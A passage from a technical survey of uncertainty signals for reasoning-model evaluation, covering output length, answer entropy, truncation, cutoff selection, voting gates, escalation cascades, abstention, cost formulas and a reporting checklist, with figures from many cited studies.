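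Truncation accounts for part of the high scores. An output truncated before it gives an answer has the maximum length and counts as wrong, so ranking by length places it above almost every success. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on AIME, 28% of failures are truncated without an answer. At that share, an overall AUROC of 0.90 would correspond to about 0.86 among the failures that gave an answer.

Researchers disagree about why trace length signals uncertainty. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) compared models on ten datasets before and after they were trained to reason. Length became a useful signal only after this training. It was then about as good as asking the model how confident it was, with the two average AUROCs within 0.03 of each other. Putting the two signals on the same scale and adding them gave the best result in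 110 of 120 tests of the larger models.

Devic and colleagues explain this with "forking tokens", words such as "maybe" and "wait" at which the model's next-token probabilities are spread out and the text could continue in several ways. Outputs with more of these tokens are usually longer. Length was still a signal of correctness when they controlled for problem difficulty and for a tendency of GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, to affect length. They conclude that training to reason changes the relationship between length and correctness.

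Althoubi found no such difference on MATH-500. Length had an average AUROC of 0.872 for models with reasoning on and 0.878 for the others. The highest score, 0.929, came from Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training. Althoubi attributes the disagreement to the answer format. Devic and colleagues used mostly factual and multiple-choice questions, and responses to these vary little in length, whereas the solution to a competition problem may take a few lines or many pages.

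Althoubi also questions the role of forking tokens. Counting hedging words predicted Qwen3-8B's errors on MATH-500 with an AUROC of 0.807, but the AUROC fell to 0.474 after correcting for output length. In that test, hedging words predicted errors only because longer outputs contain more of them.

Althoubi's result shows that length can be a strong signal without reasoning training. It is weaker evidence that format explains the difference, because some datasets in the other study, such as TriviaQA, have no answer options. Variation in how much work each question requires seems a better explanation than format alone. Putting the same problems in both formats would test this.

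Length also transfers poorly between benchmarks. For all eight models, its AUROC was lower on the other four benchmarks combined than on MATH-500, by 0.08 to 0.22. Some of the drop is because two of those four are multiple-choice tests. A fixed length cutoff would transfer even worse, since with reasoning enabled, Qwen3-8B writes about three times as much on an average AIME problem as on a MATH-500 problem.

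The length of a single output is a poor guide to whether it is correct. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong output was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median correct one on four benchmarks, but that the two distributions overlapped substantially. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) reports that discarding AIME 2024 outputs of more than 12,000 words removed 29.9% of outputs and raised accuracy from 73.2% to 80.6%. These figures imply that about 56% of the discarded outputs were correct.

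Tightening the length limit eventually lowered accuracy on the remaining outputs, which was 82.9% with a limit of 10,000 words but only 71.9% with 8,000. The outputs between 8,000 and 10,000 words must therefore have been right more often than the shorter ones. Some short outputs may come from models that stopped before working the problem through.

On some tasks, longer outputs are slightly better. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found almost no correlation between length and score, although Claude Opus 4.5's average score rose from 0.50 for its shortest quarter of outputs to 0.58 for its longest.

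Problem length is known before any sampling, but it predicts failure less well. *Too long; didn't solve* (Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy, 2026) tested five models on 607 hard mathematics problems. The average failure rate had a rank correlation of 0.28 with question length and 0.32 with the length of the human-written solution. Long outputs may also occur partly because some problems take more steps.

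### Reading the two signals together

Invalid outputs make answer entropy harder to interpret because the missing answers are not a random sample. The outputs that finish are usually the shorter ones. If their answers agree, the problem may have a quick correct solution, or the answers may all come from the same flawed shortcut while more careful attempts ran out of tokens. Letting the truncated outputs continue shows whether they reach the same answer.

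If valid answers vary widely and many outputs are invalid, the model may be far from a solution. But an output length limit that is too low can produce the same pattern, because it cuts off long attempts and can lead the model to guess if the prompt states the limit. The evaluator should therefore raise the limit before drawing more samples.

In the table, "evidence" means a study measured how often answers with that pattern were wrong, and "inference" means the explanation follows from what researchers know about each signal separately. The scores in the second row are for single answers, so the idea that the model can never solve such a problem is still an inference.

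| Valid answers | Invalid share | Likely explanations | Next test | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly agree (low entropy) | Low | The model solves the problem or repeats one mistake | Reword the question or shuffle the options, then ask a more accurate model | Evidence: Ding found that 48% of GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers on GPQA-Diamond were wrong |
| Scatter (high entropy) | Low | The pass rate is low, or the problem has several correct answers | Draw more samples and check each answer | Evidence: entropy had an average AUROC of 0.83 to 0.88 in Althoubi's data |
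| Mostly agree (low entropy) | High | The limit is too low, the parser is failing, or only quick attempts finish | Check the parser, then let truncated outputs continue | Inference |
| Scatter (high entropy) | High | The problem is beyond the model, or the limit is too low for it | Raise the limit, then draw more samples if the answers still scatter | Inference |

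## Setting a threshold, testing the flag and acting on it

To act on answer diversity or invalid outputs, an evaluator first sets a cutoff, such as "at least 1.5 bits of answer entropy" or "at least 30% invalid outputs", and flags the problems that meet it. The evaluator chooses the cutoff using problems with known answers, then checks that acting on the flagged problems works better than acting on the same number of problems picked at random.

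### Choosing and testing the cutoff

The labeled problems should resemble the ones the flag will be used on in subject, difficulty and answer format, and the evaluator should run the same model on them with the same settings. Each problem needs two separate sets of samples, for instance 64 to decide whether it counts as unsolvable and 16 to compute the signal. If one set served both purposes, an unlucky run of outputs would affect both the label and the signal, and the flag would look more accurate than it is.

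The evaluator then splits the problems at random into two halves, keeping all the samples of a problem together, and chooses the cutoff on one half and tests it once on the other. Bahuguna followed this pattern in the voting study on GPQA-Diamond, forming hypotheses on 47 problems, recording them with their pass marks, and testing them on the other 151. But the same study chose an entropy cutoff from 40 candidates by comparing their scores on those 151 problems, and reported the best score, which Bahuguna acknowledges is optimistic as a result.

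The best cutoff depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that giving up on a solvable problem loses $40 and continuing with an unsolvable one wastes $10. If p is the probability that a problem is unsolvable, giving up loses 40(1 − p) dollars on average and continuing wastes 10p dollars. Giving up is therefore cheaper only when p is above 80%. The evaluator can try every possible cutoff on the first half of the problems, add up the cost of the resulting mistakes and keep the cutoff with the lowest total.

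The test result needs a confidence interval, and the standard way to compute one is the bootstrap. It draws problems at random from the test half, with replacement, keeps all the outputs for each problem drawn, and recomputes the result. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing single outputs instead of whole problems would make the interval too narrow, because 16 outputs on one problem are not 16 independent tests of the flag.

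The number of unsolvable problems in the test half matters most. If the flag catches 16 out of 20, the 95% interval for its true catch rate runs from 56% to 94%. If it catches 80 out of 100, the interval runs from 71% to 87%. Very small tests can be badly misleading. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes a signal whose AUROC was 0.60 to 0.63 on 15 questions but 0.50 to 0.53, or about chance, on 100.

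An entropy flag should also beat simpler flags. The evaluator can build one flag from output length alone and another from the majority share alone, set all three flags to mark the same number of problems, and compare how many unsolvable problems each catches. Althoubi recommends reporting the result for length beside any new signal, because a signal that does no better than length may only be measuring length. If entropy does no better than the majority share, the rest of the answer distribution adds nothing useful.

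Pishehvar and colleagues also compare semantic entropy with predictions based on the problem alone. On synthetic arithmetic problems, semantic entropy over ten samples predicted a small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. Multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations, which requires no model, scored 0.839 and 0.830, so entropy added little information beyond the length of the sum. On the word problems of GSM8K, entropy scored 0.871 while the number of calculation steps in the reference solution scored only 0.649, so entropy did contain information about the particular problem beyond its number of steps.

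### How the share of unsolvable problems changes the result

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 problems are unsolvable, and that a flag catches 80% of them and wrongly marks 20% of the rest. It marks 80 unsolvable problems and 180 solvable ones, so it is right only 31% of the time. When half the problems are unsolvable, the same flag is right 80% of the time:

| | 100 of 1,000 unsolvable | 500 of 1,000 unsolvable |
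|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable problems with a flag | 80 | 400 |
| Solvable problems with a flag | 180 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | 31% | 80% |
| Unsolvable problems without a flag | 20 of 740 (2.7%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |

The calculation is easier in odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a problem is unsolvable by its catch rate divided by its false-alarm rate, here 80/20, or 4. Odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9, a probability of 31%, and odds of 1 to 1 become 4 to 1, or 80%. If only a tenth of the problems are unsolvable, a flag with the same catch rate would need a false-alarm rate of about 2.2% for 80% of the problems it flags to be unsolvable.

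The comparison assumes that the two rates stay the same. But a set with more unsolvable problems probably also has more problems that the model solves only occasionally, and their scattered answers would raise the false-alarm rate.

A flag that is right 31% of the time can still save work. If a person needs half an hour to check a problem, checking all 1,000 takes 500 hours and finds 100 unsolvable ones, or five hours for each one found. Checking only the 260 flagged problems takes 130 hours and finds 80, or about 1.6 hours each. But the same flag would be a poor reason to abandon a problem in the earlier example, where giving up made sense only if the chance that the problem was unsolvable was above 80%.

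### Moving a cutoff to another model or benchmark

A cutoff chosen on one set of problems usually flags a similar share of new problems of the same kind. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) chose cutoffs on one half of a dataset so that a model would decline a given share of the questions. It reports that the share declined on the other half was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average, for every model and dataset. This result doesn't show that the flags are right.

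Cutoffs transfer less well to another model. Althoubi trained selectors, formulas that combine six signals into an estimated probability that an answer is correct, each on one family of models, and applied them to other families. The selectors still ranked answers fairly well. In five of six transfers, the AUROC was between 0.806 and 0.864, close to the 0.819 to 0.870 that selectors achieved on their own families. In the sixth, from Gemma-3 to Qwen3, it was 0.728.

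Their probabilities were much less reliable. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between the estimated probability and the share of answers that are correct. If a selector gives a group of answers a 90% chance of being right and only 60% are, the gap for that group is 0.30. A selector trained on Gemma-3 had an error of 0.343 on the Olmo-3 models, compared with 0.097 for a selector trained on Olmo-3. Using the same probability threshold with both selectors would have meant accepting very different answers, even though the two ranked answers similarly.

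Moving between datasets can cause the same problem. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes a test in which researchers used one dataset to set a cutoff on the probability that a model assigns to its own answer being true, then applied that cutoff to another dataset. The cutoff fell at a different point in the ranking, but the ranking did not change. In such cases, the evaluator can keep the signal and needs only a modest set of labeled problems from the new dataset to choose a new cutoff.

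A signal can also reverse direction. In the selector that Althoubi fitted to Qwen3-8B, a higher probability at the answer token counted as evidence of a correct answer when reasoning mode was off and of a wrong answer when it was on. Changing the cutoff would not fix this, because the flag would have to mark high probabilities instead of low ones. An evaluator should therefore recheck the signal's direction after changing the model or its reasoning mode.

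### The possible actions

Once a problem has a flag, the evaluator has five main options:

| Action | When it helps | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Draw more samples | The model is sometimes right, and voting or a checker can find the correct answer | More votes for the same wrong answer |
| Raise the token limit | Outputs reach the limit while still making progress | Loops use up the extra tokens |
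| Use a stronger model | That model does better on the flagged problems | Both models fail |
| Abstain | A wrong answer costs more than no answer | Losing correct answers |
| Ask a person | Someone can solve the problem or check an answer | Time spent on false alarms |

Answer diversity and invalid outputs together help narrow down how to handle a flagged problem. If many outputs are truncated, raising the output length limit is the first thing to try. Studies of the remaining options have had mixed results.

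### Deciding when to vote

Drawing more samples and voting can make results worse. Voting over 64 samples lowered the chance of a correct result on 56.6% of GPQA-Diamond questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, although Llama's average accuracy rose from 27.3% to 31.3%. If a flag could identify the questions that voting harms, the evaluator could use fewer samples on those. Bahuguna calculated that an evaluator who knew the best number of samples for each question would reach 48.6% accuracy with Qwen and 44.0% with Llama. These figures are somewhat too high because Bahuguna used the same samples to choose the number and to measure accuracy.

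Bahuguna tested two such flags, called gates. The agreement gate draws eight samples and returns their most common answer if at least 75% of them agree. Otherwise, it returns the most common answer among 64 samples. Its accuracy was 36.8% with Qwen and 31.2% with Llama, compared with 36.9% and 31.3% for always voting over 64 samples. None of the 22 versions tested did meaningfully better than always voting. The agreement gate used fewer samples, averaging 40 for Qwen and 46 for Llama.

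The other gate uses token entropy from four samples. On the 151 test problems, it was also within about 0.1 percentage points of always voting, even though choosing its cutoff on those problems gave it an advantage.

Agreement was a poor predictor of whether these models' answers were right. When at least 75% of Llama's samples agreed, the majority answer was right on only 28.6% of questions, compared with 30.4% when fewer than half agreed. But Llama's accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so any gate had little knowledge to detect. The test was also imprecise, since the agreement gate captured an estimated 0.8% of the improvement available to Qwen over always voting, with a 95% interval from −89% to 68%.

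Votes can also be weighted by a confidence signal. Althoubi compared seven ways of doing this with plain majority voting, on eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 comparisons showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, only five had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, so weighting had few opportunities to help. Althoubi used only eight samples per problem, so weighting might still help in larger votes. Althoubi also did not test methods that discard low-confidence samples before voting.

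Agreement is more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. Ding simulated a rule that stops once the answers reach a consensus. It used an average of 19.8 samples instead of 50, with the same error rate. *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* instead sets the number of samples in advance from the predicted answer entropy Ĥ:

number of samples = 1 + (N − 1) × Ĥ / log₂ N

With a maximum of N = 40 samples, a problem with a predicted entropy of 1 bit gets about eight samples, and one with 3 bits gets about 23. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B had the same accuracy as with 40 samples per problem, 80.6%, but used 71% fewer tokens. The largest saving for any model and benchmark was 77%. Accuracy mostly stayed within a few points of ordinary voting, so this method reduces token use but doesn't let the model solve many more problems.

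### Sending problems to a stronger model

A cascade is a system that passes some problems from a small, cheap model to a larger, more expensive one, which is called escalation. According to *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of automated grading, a cascade works only if the small model does worse on the cases it escalates than on those it keeps, and the large model does better than the small one on the escalated cases.

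Escalating questions may not help when the larger model is no more accurate. Ding's cascade escalated low-agreement questions from GPT-4.1 nano to mini and then to the full GPT-4.1. Its best accuracy was 36%, compared with 34% for random escalation and the 44% a perfect router could have reached. Mini alone reached 40% and the full GPT-4.1 only 33%, so escalating from mini to the full model tended to lower accuracy. Agreement was slightly better than chance at choosing which questions to escalate, but the evaluator would have done better by checking each model's accuracy first and using mini alone.

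The hardest problems may not benefit most from escalation, even when the larger model is better overall. Escalation corrects an answer only if the small model fails and the larger one succeeds. Both models succeed on easy problems and fail on the hardest ones, so the benefit tends to peak in between. In Pishehvar and colleagues' GSM8K test, semantic entropy predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871, but it predicted which errors the larger model would correct with an AUROC of only 0.734.

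Bao and colleagues measured this benefit on 200 problems, comparing GPT-5.4 with the average of two weaker models, Gemma and Phi:

| Difficulty | Problems | Weaker models | GPT-5.4 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 33 | 0% | 33.3% | 33.3 |
| Hard | 35 | 22.9% | 68.6% | 45.7 |
| Easy | 37 | 60.8% | 91.9% | 31.1 |
| Easiest | 95 | 100% | 93.7% | −6.3 |

The gain from escalating was largest on the hard problems but still substantial on the hardest. How much it drops on the hardest problems depends on the stronger model. Escalating the hardest 33 would have gained nothing if GPT-5.4 had solved none of them, while a model that solved nearly all of them would have produced the largest gain there.

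Bao and colleagues therefore escalated only problems with moderate uncertainty. They passed a question from Qwen3-8B or Phi-4 to GPT-5.5 if agreement among the model's answers to reworded versions of the question fell between two cutoffs. They chose the cutoffs on 30 questions from each of four datasets and tested them on 70 others. For each model, they capped escalation at 10% or 20% of questions. In all four cases, their policy beat the best alternative, usually random escalation, with gains of 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 4.4 percentage points.

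With 280 test questions per model, the three small gains are two questions or fewer each, and the largest gain is about 12 questions. Using two cutoffs makes sense, but these gains are only weak evidence for it. Choosing two cutoffs from 30 questions is also likely to fit some noise.

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derived a formula for the problem of shared difficulty. Let a₁ and a₂ be the accuracies of the small and large models. Let A₁ and A₂ be the AUROCs with which the small model's confidence predicts the correct answers of the small and the large model. Averaged over all possible escalation rates, the gain over random escalation is

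a₁(1 − a₁)(A₁ − ½) − a₂(1 − a₂)(A₂ − ½)

Suppose the small model is right half the time, the large one is right 70% of the time, and A₁ is 0.85. If the small model's confidence is unrelated to the large model's success, A₂ is 0.5 and the average gain is 8.75 percentage points. If the confidence mostly reflects how hard a problem is for any model, A₂ might be 0.75, and the gain falls to 3.5 points. The flag predicts the small model's errors equally well in both cases, so a high AUROC for failure does not guarantee that escalation will help much. This matters for answer entropy, which partly tracks how hard a problem is for any model.

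Cascades can still be worthwhile. Bouchard built them from a pool of eight models and evaluated them on five benchmarks, using half the questions to choose the models and cutoffs and the other half for testing. Two-model cascades beat the best single model available for the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model did not raise accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons and never raised it by more than 0.43 points. Bouchard used confidence scores that come with the first output, so these results do not include the cost of repeated sampling.

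### Whether the flag costs more than it saves

The cost of repeated sampling can cancel out the benefit of a cascade. If the small model answers each question k times, the large model costs g times as much per answer, and the system escalates a share r of the questions, the average cost per question is k + rg. Always using the large model costs g, so the cascade is cheaper only if

g > k / (1 − r)

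A cascade that draws ten samples from the small model and escalates 30% of problems saves money only if the large model costs more than about 14 times as much as the small one. Pishehvar and colleagues tested a cascade on GSM8K using Gemma-3 models with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. It answered 52.8% of 250 questions correctly when it escalated 56% of them, compared with 43.5% for random escalation and 48.4% for the large model alone. But its cost, roughly estimated from model size, was 39% higher than that of always using the large model. With five samples instead of ten, the cascade was slightly cheaper than the large model and at least as accurate, and the AUROC for detecting the small model's errors barely changed.

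The large model's 48.4% is suspiciously low for grade-school problems. The same model, Gemma-3-12B, scored at least 84% on the harder MATH-500 in Althoubi's tests, which allowed up to 32,768 tokens. Pishehvar and colleagues limited outputs to 256 tokens, which probably cut many solutions short. With a higher limit, always using the large model might have been simpler and more accurate than the cascade.

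*Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) reports larger gains from routing by semantic entropy over five samples. Accuracy rose by an average of 22.0 percentage points when the larger model came from a different family and 6.8 points when it came from the same one. The larger model's quality seems to explain this difference better than its family does. Both cross-family pairs used Phi-3.5-mini, and Qwen2.5-0.5B gained more from a larger Qwen model (20.8 points) than from Phi (18.0).

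These gains are measured against the small model alone. Mudgal did not test sending every question to the larger model, so much of the improvement may come from using a better model. Mudgal also set the cutoffs using only 15 questions per dataset, averaging the entropy of those the small model answered correctly. For a model that is right 20% of the time, that average would rest on about three questions. For Gemma-3-1B, the flag never marked any questions because the model gave the same wrong answers every time.

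A flag's value is also easy to overstate without a random baseline. In *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters answered 49.5% of 8,398 questions correctly, and one with 1.7 billion answered 67.5%. Sending the most uncertain 20% of questions to the larger model raised accuracy to 53.9%, but sending a random 20% would have raised it to about 53.1%, so the uncertainty signal added less than one percentage point.

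That signal needed no extra computation because it used the entropy from the small model's first pass. The study also tried running a second pass on each question to check its sensitivity to the order of the options. Escalating 20% of the questions this way gave an accuracy of 56.7%. With the same total computation, the study could use the first-pass entropy to escalate 51% of the questions and reach 61.3%. Using the computation to send more questions to the larger model therefore raised accuracy more than using it to improve the flag.

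### Abstaining, retrying and asking a person

Some of the clearest positive results are for abstention. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) asked four models 130 questions five times each. The questions covered school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge and simple formatting tasks. The majority answer was wrong 9.5% of the time when all five answers agreed and 61.6% of the time when they did not. Abstaining whenever the answers disagreed left 81.0% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 90.5%, compared with about 81% on the full set.

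The flag caught 61 of 101 errors and wrongly marked 38 of 419 correct answers, so being flagged multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by about 6.7. At the same rates, if only 5% of the answers in another set were wrong, about 26% of the flagged answers would be errors. The 40 errors it missed were consistent errors.

Two details make the result look more robust than it is. On the formatting tasks, the program recorded only whether each output followed the instructions, so entropy measured disagreement among pass/fail grades rather than answers. Its AUROC was 0.963 there but only 0.656 on multiple choice and 0.680 on mathematics. The second detail is that, with five samples, the lowest possible entropy above zero is just over 0.5 nats, when four answers agree and one differs. Every cutoff up to 0.5 therefore accepts only unanimous answers, so the identical results that Arana and colleagues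 found across these cutoffs don't support their conclusion that the policy needs no careful tuning. Raising the cutoff to 0.6 let in the four-to-one splits, where slightly fewer than half of the majority answers were right, and accuracy fell to 84.2%.

Instead of abstaining, the system can try again in a different way. When Arana and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step on the questions with disagreement, accuracy rose from 80.6% to 92.3%. Doing so on every question gave 100% accuracy but used 29% more tokens than doing so only on those with disagreement. The perfect score is suspicious because GPT-4o mini had been right on only 60% of the multiple-choice questions. Arana and colleagues also caution that part of the gain comes from step-by-step prompting itself. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well disagreement selects the questions that need another try.

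If a person will review the flagged problems, their available time can set the cutoff. A reviewer who can check 50 problems a week should take the 50 with the strongest warning signs, whatever their entropy. This needs only a good ranking, which usually transfers better than a fixed cutoff. The reviewer should also check a few unflagged problems each week, because those where the model repeats the same wrong answer will be among them.

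A cascade can combine these actions by sending moderately uncertain problems to a stronger model and the most uncertain ones to a person. To set the boundary between the two groups, the evaluator should measure how often the stronger model succeeds at each level of uncertainty.

### A reporting checklist

A report on a flag should let readers repeat the test and work out how the flag would perform with a different share of unsolvable problems. It should give:

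- the model version, date, prompt, reasoning mode, sampling settings, token limit and number of samples per problem
- the definition of "unsolvable", including how many samples failed, how the evaluator checked the reference answers, and whether the label and the signal came from separate samples
- the formula for the signal and the treatment of invalid outputs, with the shares of invalid and truncated outputs for each benchmark
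- the cutoff, the data that determined it, and whether the evaluator fixed it before seeing the test results
- the number of solvable and unsolvable test problems with and without a flag, with confidence intervals from resampling whole problems
- the same results for flags based on output length, the majority share and the question alone, and the guessing ceiling for multiple-choice tests
- the accuracy and total cost after acting on the flag, compared with never acting, always acting and acting on the same number of random problems
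- the results on any other model or benchmark, both with the original cutoff and with a new one
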